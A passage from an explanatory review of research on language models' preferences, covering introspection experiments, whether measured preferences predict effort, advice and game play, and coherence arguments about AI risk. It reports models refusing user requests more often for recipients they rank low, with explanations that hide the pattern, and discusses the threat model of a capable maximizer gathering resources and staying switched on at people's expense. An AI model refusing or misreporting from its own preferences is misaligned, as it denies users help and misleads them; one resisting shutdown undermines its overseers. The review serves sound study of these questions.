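The researchers also tried to change the models' motivation. When the prompt called a task too difficult to be worth the effort, the models rated it lower and chose it in 12.5% of pairs on average. A promised reward of $1,000 raised the ratings and increased the share to 81%. Morris and colleagues recommended a similar test for people, but in this experiment the prompt stated the cause of the change, so a model could adjust both its ratings and its choices without examining itself.

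Ratings and choices also didn't always change in the same direction. Threats of punishment generally raised the models' ratings, but GPT-4o chose the threatened task slightly less often (43% of pairs, down from 51%). It also chose the higher-rated task in only 49% of pairs, down from 66%.

Anyone could guess that planning a vacation is more appealing than counting to a billion. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with people's guesses about how motivated a typical human would be. The tasks also included some that models can't do, such as physical work, and some that they should refuse. The study doesn't test whether one model's ratings predict another model's choices as well as its own. They might, given how similarly the models in Wang and colleagues' study ranked categories of questions. The ratings are therefore evidence that models' reports agree with their choices, but not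 that models learn their preferences through introspection.

### Letting a model answer "it depends"

The measured agreement can also depend on which answers a model is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, 24 models compared 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action. The study calculates the correlation between the ranking of values from the comparisons and the ranking from the dilemmas.

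| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Model must choose | Model must choose | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Model must choose | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The first and second rows show results for the same models. When the prompt allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions, between 48% and 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model, and the study leaves these out of the rankings. The remaining comparisons are those on which the model has a firm view, and they match its choices better. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time. This left too few choices for a reliable ranking, since a value that wins its only decisive comparison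 has a perfect record.

The higher correlation fairly measures how well models describe their firm priorities, but not how well they describe the rest. If a model's priorities vary with the situation, "it depends" is the most accurate answer it could give, and forcing it to rank all 16 values would make its self-description less accurate.

The choice of format also affects whether more capable models seem to describe themselves better. Across the 16 models with a capability score, more capable ones showed closer agreement when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.58). In the other two formats, capability and agreement were not clearly related (−0.20 and −0.04).

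Gu and colleagues report large gaps between the principles models favored in general questions and those they favored in particular cases. The share of answers favoring a given principle differed between the two by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was neutral on 84% of the general questions. The particular cases were also hypothetical, so the study did not compare what models say with what they choose when their choices have consequences.

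Some of the general questions were about people rather than the model, such as whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. When GPT then had to choose a partner, it chose the better-looking candidate as "Peter" and the one with the higher income as "Kate". It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender, the only relevant difference between the prompts. This is better evidence of poor self-knowledge than the average gap, because the explanation left out what had changed the choice.

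### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how general the questions were. Rating a task is almost the same as deciding whether to choose it. To report how heavily it weighs a missed illness or to rank 16 values, a model has to summarize many choices, most of which it has never made or can't remember. Blandfort and Pawar's models did better when they saw the exact questions, though their predictions about AI systems in general improved too. Describing the specific patient didn't reliably help in Yamin and colleagues' study, where the models still had to put numbers on their priorities. It made the reports slightly more accurate for two models, no different for one and less accurate for DeepSeek R1.

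Whether a model can see its earlier answers also matters. Gu and colleagues warn that if a model is asked about its principles and then given a choice in the same chat, it may choose whatever fits the principle it has just endorsed. They recommend starting a new chat for each question. In the motivation study, the ratings models gave after a task, with their work still in view, correlated with the quality of that work at 0.41, compared with 0.33 for ratings given beforehand. The later ratings may be more accurate only because the model could read what it had written, as anyone else could.

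People can remember their choices, but in Morris and colleagues' studies they still described their own preferences more accurately than observers who saw the same choices. Blandfort and Pawar's models forecast how often they would misbehave, and did worse than an analyst with the same record. The comparison isn't exact, because the people were reporting preferences rather than forecasting behavior. The analyst may also have been better at forecasting in general than some of the models.

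The studies also set different standards for success. Suppose that every model rates puzzles at 80 and data entry at 30, and always chooses puzzles. Each model's ratings match its choices perfectly, but the models could swap ratings and nothing would change. This would count as success in the motivation study, while Blandfort and Pawar would find no self-knowledge. Their results are therefore compatible. A generic report is enough to predict whether a model will choose puzzles, but not to identify a model that behaves differently from the rest.

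Yamin and colleagues' test requires only that a model's reported costs fit its own decisions, so a generic report could pass. Most of the reported costs still fit poorly, although the test was harder than necessary because it asked what the costs *should* be.

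## Experiments with preferences trained into a model

*Self-Interpretability* trained models on choices that followed hidden random weights, then asked them to report those weights. It used random weights because a generic self-description would be unlikely to match them. The researchers could also check the models' choices against the known weights.

### Macbeth buys a condo

Plunkett and colleagues set up choices for 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height, and each character had five random weights between −100 and 100. A character always took the option with the higher score:

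score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Here wᵢ is the weight on an attribute, and xᵢ is the option's value for that attribute, scaled from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest). Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for size and +40 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in these attributes. A condo at 0.9 for size and 0.8 for ceiling height scores −72 + 32 = −40 on these two attributes. One at 0.3 and 0.4 scores −24 + 16 = −8, so Macbeth chooses the smaller condo with the lower ceilings, although common sense would suggest the opposite.

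The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which means that they continued the models' training on new examples. They used 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all.
2. The models made 50 new choices for each character, each in a separate conversation. The researchers estimated the weights that best explained these choices.
3. In other conversations, the models saw a pair of options and reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, without giving their choice. They did this ten times for each character, and the researchers averaged the answers.
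4. The original models, without the fine-tuning, answered the same questions about weights.

The separate conversations kept the models from working out their weights by rereading their choices. Fine-tuning might not fully replace a model's usual preferences, and a model could use common sense to guess what remained of them, so the last step checked for this.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
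|---|---|---|
| Trained weights and the weights behind the choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports and the weights behind the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The original model's reports and those same weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The models had therefore learned the preferences well and could describe them moderately well. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. Each figure pools 500 weights from all 100 characters, so it doesn't show whether a model described every character fairly well or some very well and others badly.

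### Training for better reports

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to describe themselves by showing them correct reports for 50 of the characters. They tested the models on the other 50 and repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlation between reports and choices rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. Morris and colleagues found a correlation close to these, 0.80, in one of their studies of people, but those people had no practice at reporting.

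The researchers also tested preferences that the models already had. They introduced 100 new characters without training the models on any of the characters' choices, so a model had to decide for itself, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The training on reports raised the correlation here too, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the results with random weights. A model can use common sense about Valjean both to choose his cereal and to report what he cares about. The correct examples used in training may also have taught the model when to use a minus sign, without teaching it anything about itself. The prompt asked how heavily the model weighed each attribute on a scale from −100 to 100, but didn't explain what a negative number meant. A model that prefers cheaper cereal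 might therefore report +80 for price because price matters a lot, even though its choices give price a negative weight.

The researchers also tested only choices between options with several attributes, so we don't know how far the benefit extends. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behavior, such as how often they gave in to users. The models then predicted the recorded behavior better, but the improvement didn't transfer broadly to other behaviors. The fine-tuning also changed the behavior itself, so the models were partly describing how they behaved before it. Training on reports might also change a model's choices, so researchers should measure them again afterwards.

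Training can also create an ability that the original model lacked. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), eight models had to report whether researchers had interfered with their internal activity. They did no better than guessing, although simple classifiers that read the same activity reached accuracies of 75% and 96%, where chance was 50%. A model fine-tuned for this kind of task was almost perfect. Success after such training therefore doesn't show what other models can do. Plunkett and colleagues' first result avoids this problem, because they had trained the models only on choices before asking for reports.

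### Recalling a fact

Random weights rule out common sense as the explanation for an accurate report, but they leave others. While learning Macbeth's choices, a model may also have stored the fact that Macbeth likes small condos. It could then recall this fact when it reports his weights, as we might know a friend's taste from watching them shop. Plunkett and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. It is more plausible because the model was prompted to decide on behalf of a character. An accurate report might therefore reflect what the model knows about Macbeth rather than what it knows about itself.

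Singh and colleagues consider this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they think it leaves open whether models introspect in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states as states. Their own experiments, which don't involve preferences, show how a report can be accurate without such introspection. In some earlier studies, researchers sorted sentences by patterns in a model's internal activity, showed the model labeled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could label the new sentences just as well from the input alone.

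They also reexamined an experiment in which models detected that researchers had added a concept to their internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could often detect this, but they also reported interference when the researchers had only written in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Even when the models were allowed to answer that the prompt was responsible, they failed to tell the two cases apart. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

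Whether a model's reports of its preferences are introspective depends largely on how it stores the fact about Macbeth. If the same stored information produces both its choices and its reports, changing that information would change both. The reports would then be caused in the way introspective access requires, even if they failed Singh and colleagues' stricter test. If the model keeps a separate description of Macbeth, its choices could change while its reports stayed the same.

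### Inferring the weights from choices

An outsider can also discover the weights by watching the model choose, which is how the researchers measured them. Singh and colleagues point out that the model has an advantage only over an observer who can't ask it to make choices.

The reports probably fail the stricter test described earlier, which requires them to be more accurate than a third party's estimates made with the same resources. If a model followed its weights exactly, ten random choices would let a third party estimate a character's five weights with a correlation of roughly 0.75. The researchers averaged ten reports for each character, and the correlation was lower than this before the second round of training and about the same after it. A choice also takes less computation than a report, since the model answers with one letter instead of five numbers.

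### Simulating a choice

In 2024 Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character. Each model predicted its own answers better than a second model did after being trained on the same facts about it. But a model could succeed by working out its answer internally and reading off the feature, much as we might find the second letter of a word by spelling it in our heads. This uses information that isn't in the prompt, but it doesn't require any knowledge of how the model reaches its answer.

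Simulation might also explain accurate weights. The prompt for a report included two options, to put the model in the mindset of making a decision. A model could work out which condo Macbeth would take and then report weights that fit, as people in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for whatever they thought they had chosen. If Macbeth would take the smaller condo with lower ceilings, the model might report negative weights for size and ceiling height. It would be wrong about the ceilings in the example above, but averaging ten reports would cancel out some of these errors.

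Researchers could test this by checking whether a model's reported weights change with the options in the prompt. The weights should stay much the same if the model recalls them, but vary if it makes them up to fit a simulated choice.

### Looking for a shared cause

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeats the experiment with Qwen3 models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. The paper calls a report *faithful* if it matches the weights behind the model's choices and *grounded* if it arises from the process that produces them, and counts a report as introspection only if it is both.

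The researchers trained models ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on the characters' choices. In all of them, the weights behind the model's choices came to match the trained weights closely, with correlations of about 0.9. But only the largest showed signs of learning to describe its new preferences. For reasons the study doesn't explain, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations between their reports and their choices, so they tended to report the reverse of what they chose.

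After adjusting the training settings, the researchers saw accurate reports emerge in the largest model long after accurate choices:

| Training steps | Trained weights and choices | Choices and reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The researchers never trained this model on reports, and it didn't describe its choices accurately as soon as it learned to make them. Gemma 4 31B didn't show this delay: its reports either became accurate along with the choices or stayed inaccurate. When the researchers let the Qwen model reason before answering, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, though they checked this in only one training run.

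The accuracy of a model's reports also seems to depend on where its preferences are stored in the stack of layers that process text one after another. The faithful version of the Qwen model stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful one. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model made its reports much more accurate than training all of them, while training only later layers didn't help. The study suggests that a model can describe a preference only if it is stored early enough for the layers that put things into words to use it.

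To look for a shared cause, the researchers trained 32 pairs of adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a model. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character's choices, but one was added to the model from step 1,000 and the other to the model from step 3,000. The adapters on both models chose about equally well, but only those on the later model reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

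The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Individual adapters varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.10, so the score can separate the groups on average but can't reliably classify a single adapter. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

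This is the best evidence so far that accurate reports don't rely entirely on a separate description of the character. But it doesn't rule out simulation, because a model that simulates a choice before reporting would also use the same parts for both tasks. Since every accurate adapter was on the later model, some other difference between the two models might also explain the result. In the earlier model alone, reports were more accurate for characters with more similar patterns, but the correlation was only 0.20 (interval 0.01 to 0.38).

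### Predicting oneself and a near twin

A model with privileged knowledge of itself should describe itself better than it describes a nearly identical model. Song, Mahowald and Hu tested this with 21 open models, from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They chose grammar and word prediction because they could measure a model's leanings directly from the probabilities it assigns to text.

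In the grammar test, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. They also asked the model which was better or whether each was acceptable. Then they calculated how well its answers matched its own probabilities and those of every other model. A model always resembles itself most, so they accounted for how similar each pair of models' probabilities were. Some of the models differed only in the random starting point of their training.

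The models had no advantage in predicting themselves. They judged the sentences well, but even within a single model the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The researchers got the same result for word prediction, including with nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where models couldn't agree just because they both knew the right answer.

Song and colleagues' comparison is useful here, although they acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better, and knowledge of grammar isn't knowledge of preferences. They note that Binder and colleagues didn't fully control for similarity, so a model in that study may have predicted itself better only because the other model was so different. The same question arises for instilled preferences. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned from the same 5,000 choices, so GPT-4o mini's reports might fit GPT-4o's choices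 as well as its own. If they do, the reports contain only what any model would learn from those examples.

### When the question changes the state

All these tests assume that asking for a number doesn't change what the number is supposed to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found that asking can change it. They had eight models, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, hold 100 conversations each. At every turn they asked the model to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They also trained probes to measure each state from the model's internal activity, and took these measurements just before the question and again as the model began to answer.

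The ratings were only weakly related to the states measured before the question. Even where the link was clearly positive, the probe's readings from before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for readings from after it. The question shifted the measured state considerably, and a question about the length of the model's last reply shifted it just as much.

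When the researchers changed a model's internal state directly, its rating of that state moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating matched the probe for its own state better than the other three probes in only 9 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the happiness rating had a much stronger link to the probe for interest (0.77) than to the probe for happiness (0.10). Larger models' ratings weren't more specific to the right state.

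Martorell and Bianchi's result is not a strong objection to the experiments with random weights, because they studied temporary states, and asking a model a question can't change preferences stored in its parameters. The result matters more for a released model whose preferences depend on the prompt. A request for weights is a different prompt from a request for a choice, so the model could accurately describe the weights it would use at that moment and still be wrong about the ones it used in its earlier choices.

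### Weights and coherence

The experiments with instilled preferences test whether a model knows how much weight it gives each factor in a choice, but not whether it knows that its preferences are coherent. The choices in the training data follow weighted scores, so they contain no cycles, and they include no lotteries that could test independence. A model that reported every weight perfectly might still not notice if some of its other preferences were circular.

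A modified version of the experiment could test this. Researchers could randomly assign some characters to choose by weighted scores and others to take whichever option is better on more attributes, a rule that can produce cycles. After training, they could ask the model in a new conversation whether a character's choices among three particular options would form a cycle. The model might still answer by simulating the three choices, but it would have to compare them with one another, which reporting weights doesn't require.

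## Whether measured preferences predict what a model does elsewhere

A language model could rank outcomes coherently, and even describe its ranking accurately, when the ranking affects only its answers to questions about outcomes. To find out whether the ranking affects anything else, researchers have to measure it in one setting and look for its effects in another.

### Ranking an outcome and being moved by it

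A person can rank outcomes consistently without being motivated to bring them about. For example, someone may say every time that saving ten pandas is better than saving ten jellyfish, yet never do anything to save either.

If an agent can choose how hard to work, expected utility theory predicts when its ranking of outcomes should affect its effort. Suppose careful work raises a writer's chance of winning a contest from 50% to 60%, and a sponsor will fund some cause if the writer wins. If funding the cause is worth u to the writer, taking care adds 0.1 × u in expected utility. The writer should take care whenever this is more than the utility lost through the extra effort. If that loss is 0.05, the effort is justified for a cause worth 2, where care adds 0.2, but not for a cause worth 0.2, where it adds 0.02. If no utility is lost through effort, the writer should do its best for both causes,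 so equally good work wouldn't show that the writer values them equally.

### Offering models what they rank highly

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran contests like this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to each model's choices between outcomes. Some outcomes were policies, and others were saving a certain number of animals or of people of a given religion or nationality. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and type of outcome. Many of these choices must have been easy, such as whether to save 1,000 people or one.

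The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on what had gone wrong in an incident, and translated Chinese passages into English. They were told in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry was the best. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

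| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first entry won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Highly ranked outcome | Treatment at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Children's hospital, plus an instruction to try as hard as possible | Children's hospital | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Children's hospital, "world-class" writer | Children's hospital, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
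| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

These percentages leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons in the first row. No model did reliably better work for highly ranked outcomes on any of the four tasks.

The 51.2% would be hard to interpret without the other rows. Telling the models to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and made the incident reports about 66 words longer, so the models could write better entries and the judges could tell good entries from bad ones. The models also didn't ignore the sentence about the sponsor. When the offer in that sentence was harmful, such as research on bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, they wrote worse entries, even after the researchers removed refusals.

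The second row shows that the models had room to improve. An instruction to try harder led to better work than the hospital prompt did, so the models had not already been doing their best for every outcome. Outcomes they ranked highly led to no such improvement. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference.

Standard tests would have been less informative. According to a blog post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, even a strongly worded demand for effort didn't raise the models' scores on three tests of science, mathematics and programming, so a promised reward was very unlikely to show an effect there, whatever the models wanted.

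### What the null result leaves open

A commenter on the blog post objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes affected the models' work in the same kind of prompt, and that their written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. The point about reasoning is stronger, because a model trained to avoid helping with bioweapons might write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes that anyone will fund them. The effect of harmful outcomes therefore shows that the models took in the sentence describing the outcome, but not that they believed it.

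The experiment also lacks an example of a promised outcome that improved the work. The models wrote better when told to try hard, but developers train models to follow requests, so this doesn't show that a promised reward could have the same effect. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the essay or other task, which may have encouraged them to ignore the sponsor.

Preferences might also affect behavior other than the quality of someone's work. A translator who cares about pandas may work equally carefully for every client and still give more to panda charities. The study had no human comparison group, so we don't know how much people's work would vary in the same contest.

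Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably produce larger differences in quality, but there was a hint of an effect in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps, where the entry for the higher-ranked outcome won 57.3% of the time. The blog post attributes this to policies, since models seem to have done worse work for the ones they ranked lowest, which included a nationwide abortion ban and a broader death penalty. A strong dislike of these policies may have caused the worse work, or the policies may have triggered the same trained reaction as the bioweapons.

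*Do LLMs Have Desires?* proposes that we assume models lack desires until there is evidence that they have them. Its experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that these models don't write better when a prompt promises them an outcome they rank highly.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect the help they give users. They asked five models from two unnamed developers which of two potential donation recipients had the more positive impact on the world. The 72 recipients made 2,556 pairs, and each model judged every pair five times. When the models ranked 36 of the recipients directly, the order was nearly the same as in the paired comparisons (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92).

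In separate conversations, the researchers measured how the models helped users with requests that mentioned the same recipients:

| Behavior | Correlation with the model's ranking |
|---|---|
| Advising which of two recipients should get $1,000 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to choose between two recipients (more often for low-ranked ones) | 0.57 to 0.83 |
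| Answering reading questions correctly when the user would donate the prize | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, no clear link in two |
| Refusing to answer those questions (more often for low-ranked recipients) | 0.69 in one model, −0.54 in another, no clear link in a third; the other two didn't refuse |

The results on advice are less impressive than they look, because asking who does the most good is almost the same as asking who should get the money. The request to divide $100,000 even included an instruction to give more to more useful recipients. A model could answer both questions from the same beliefs about charities without wanting any of them to succeed.

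The refusals are more informative because nobody asked the models to let their opinion of a recipient affect whether they answered, yet all five refused more often when asked about recipients they ranked low. Three models also explained their refusals differently depending on the recipient. They called the donation a personal decision in 96–99% of refusals involving the most preferred quarter of recipients, compared with 51–61% for the least preferred quarter. In the reading test, models sometimes objected to cheating when the pattern of refusals suggested that the recipient was the real reason. A user who saw only one of these refusals could not detect that pattern.

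The effects on accuracy were tiny, despite the high correlations. The model with the correlation of 0.64 answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not how much it rises. With 9,427 questions per recipient, even a very small difference could show up consistently.

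Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks that required tools, with a donation to one of their five most or five least preferred recipients at stake. They found no significant differences on 53 research tasks or 16 hacking challenges. But each model made only 1,325 attempts per group on the research tasks, so chance could produce a gap of a few percentage points. An effect as small as the one in the reading test would have gone unnoticed.

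The researchers suggest two reasons why preferences had so little effect on performance. Training to be helpful may outweigh the preferences, or the preferences may be associations learned from text that produce a consistent ranking but influence little else. Experimenters could test the first explanation by checking whether models with less of this training show larger effects.

### From simple choices to games

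Performance on a task isn't the only place to look. A model's preferences might instead affect what it decides when its own interests conflict with other people's. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether preferences measured in simple choices predict decisions in games. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B 15 sets of one-off choices, such as how to divide money with someone else or whether to give some up for the climate. The same models then played three games of up to five rounds against a scripted partner, whose strategy the prompt explained:

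- In the *public goods game*, each token a player contributes costs that player something but increases the two players' combined earnings.
- In the *collective-risk dilemma*, both players may lose much of what they kept if they contribute too little between them.
- In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, both players draw on a shared stock, which collapses if they take too much.

In each setting, the researchers estimated how much weight a model gave to different results, using the formula

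U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE

Here X is the model's own money, Y is the other player's and E is the benefit to the environment. The weights m, q and v apply to money, inequality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The altruism parameter a is the share of m that goes to the other player's money.

Suppose contributing a token in the public goods game costs a player 0.6 tokens and gives the partner 0.8. If players care only about the two players' money, one with a = 0.5 gains 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1 from each token contributed and should contribute everything, while one with a = 0 should contribute nothing.

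In the simple choices, all three models valued the other player's money about as much as their own (a ≈ 0.5) and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, they gave the other player's money almost no weight (a close to 0) and the environment much less weight than before. The researchers used the preferences from the simple choices to predict what the models would do in the last round. In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted. The error was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the money instead of sharing it more evenly as predicted.

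### Changed preferences or imperfect decisions?

A model that prefers to share might still keep its tokens because it plans badly. Abels and colleagues allowed for this with a random utility model that also includes occasional random choices, a habit of repeating the previous move, and a tendency to undervalue or ignore later rounds. Poor planning can't explain the failed predictions, though, because the last round has no later rounds to plan for.

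Random error isn't a convincing explanation either. In the example above, a player who values both players' money equally should contribute everything, so choosing more carefully would make it contribute more. Only a consistent bias toward keeping tokens would make that player look selfish. The models more likely applied different priorities in the games, perhaps because the prompts led them to try to win. But the estimates can't establish this, because a bias toward keeping tokens would fit the same choices, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The formula also leaves out any motive besides money, equality and the environment. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. They also described each game in only one way, and different wording might have produced different priorities.

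The researchers also told the models what to value, using 24 descriptions of characters with different priorities. The models broadly followed these instructions, and the estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.87 to 0.92 across the three games. But models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

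For these characters, preferences and decision errors both helped to predict new choices in the same game. Predictions were worse when the researchers estimated the errors from the data but assumed that the models had exactly the intended priorities. They were also worse when the researchers estimated the priorities but assumed that the models made almost perfect decisions.

The researchers' estimates from one game usually helped predict a model's moves in another. In most cases, using these estimates predicted the next move at least as well as assuming a perfect player with the intended priorities, though it did slightly worse for Qwen in the common-pool dilemma. This is useful for forecasting, but it is weaker evidence of stable preferences because the prompts for both games contained the same instructions, and the researchers carried over their estimates of decision errors along with the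 preferences.

### How far the predictions reach

So far, measured preferences have best predicted behavior that closely resembles the original test, such as further choices between the same kinds of outcomes and advice on nearly the same question. They also predict which requests for donation advice a model will refuse, the clearest case of a preference affecting something the user didn't ask about. Preferences estimated in one game help predict choices in another, at least when a prompt tells the model what to value. But models looked more generous in simple choices about sharing money than they were in games, and how highly a model ranked a recipient had little or no consistent effect on how well it did a task.

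As described earlier, models' ratings of their own motivation predicted the quality of their work somewhat better. But the models were rating the task itself, not an outcome that depended on doing it well. In a reply to a comment, *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggests that a model saying how much it likes a task may in effect be predicting how well it will do.

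## Why coherence might matter for the alignment of AI agents

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it pursues the goals people intend it to have. One influential argument for expecting trouble starts from the axioms:

1. An agent that violates them can lose something it values and get nothing in return.
2. An agent much more capable than people would notice any such loss that people could point out, and would stop incurring it.
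3. We should therefore expect it to act as an expected utility maximizer.
4. A capable maximizer with the wrong utility function would be dangerous. Whatever it wanted, it could usually get more of it by gathering resources and staying switched on, even at people's expense.

The first step is too strong, because an agent with preferential gaps can avoid such losses. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection. He was willing to treat a very capable agent as an expected utility maximizer, but denied that we can infer anything from this about how dangerous the agent is.

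### The twitching robot

Shah imagines a robot that does nothing but twitch. We can give it the utility function

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would do a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Here h is everything that has happened so far, and a is the robot's next action. The robot scores 1 at every step, and no other behavior would score more, so it maximizes its utility, but it has no use for money or power. The same construction works for any behavior, so knowing only that an agent maximizes *some* utility function doesn't rule out any behavior.

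The construction works because it treats whole histories as the outcomes the agent cares about. Grace (2021) illustrates this in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* with a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler ends up back at the start with less money, like the victim of a money pump, but may simply have wanted to visit Paris.

We could block the construction by letting agents care only about the state of the world at a single moment. But Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, points out that this would exclude some reasonable goals. Suppose a writer wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. You might not be able to tell from the state of the world at any one moment whether she has succeeded. Limiting preferences to single moments is therefore too restrictive, although allowing preferences over whole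 histories rules nothing out.

Shah also considers a world without chance, where an AI system could predict everything perfectly. The independence and continuity axioms would have almost nothing to apply to, and the main requirement left would be a transitive ranking. A capable system with bad goals would be just as dangerous in that world, but it would be strange to think that transitivity alone could prove it.

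He doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be harmless. He thinks people will probably build AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful. Developers already reward models for results, and this training tends to eliminate behavior that wastes effort going in circles. These are good reasons to expect goal-directed AI, but they come from facts about people and training rather than from a theorem.

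### Pressure to reform

Grace replies that coherence can matter if it makes some behavior more likely, even if it rules none out. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences, not only on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behavior.

One of her examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 version that adds morning classes, and finally saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at first, for a membership without the morning classes. If the assistant wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, but weighs these two aims differently in each comparison, it has defeated its own purposes and has a reason to change. The purchases alone don't establish this, because an observer could suppose that the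 assistant wanted exactly this sequence.

Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is happy to sit and talk. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

The pressure to reform could come from the agent itself, from its developers or from competition with more coherent agents. Grace expects a reformed agent to resemble the original but with less internal conflict. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anywhere from 10 to 15 blue ones, it might settle on 12. It is far less likely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades, as the twitching robot would. Because it no longer works against itself, it will usually pursue its goals more forcefully.

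Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote, lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself:

- It can detect the incoherence.
- The likely losses are large enough to make the problem a priority.
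- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

None of these is trivial. An agent may know each of its preferences without noticing that they form a cycle, and people who see that they have broken a rule they endorsed often do not resolve the conflict.

### What are the agent's real preferences?

Ngo mainly criticizes Grace for relying on preferences inside the agent without explaining what they are. She comes closest to a definition when she suggests that a preference is something that tends to produce certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That is again a fact about behavior, so Shah's objection applies here too.

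Ngo compares utility to the health points in a computer game. A character dies when its points run out, and we could prove theorems about the points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but that doesn't mean they have health points inside them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would still be a great advance if it helped doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might help with that, but thought it would mislead anyone trying to design an artificial liver. He thought people who use utility functions to think about how to build AI make the same mistake.

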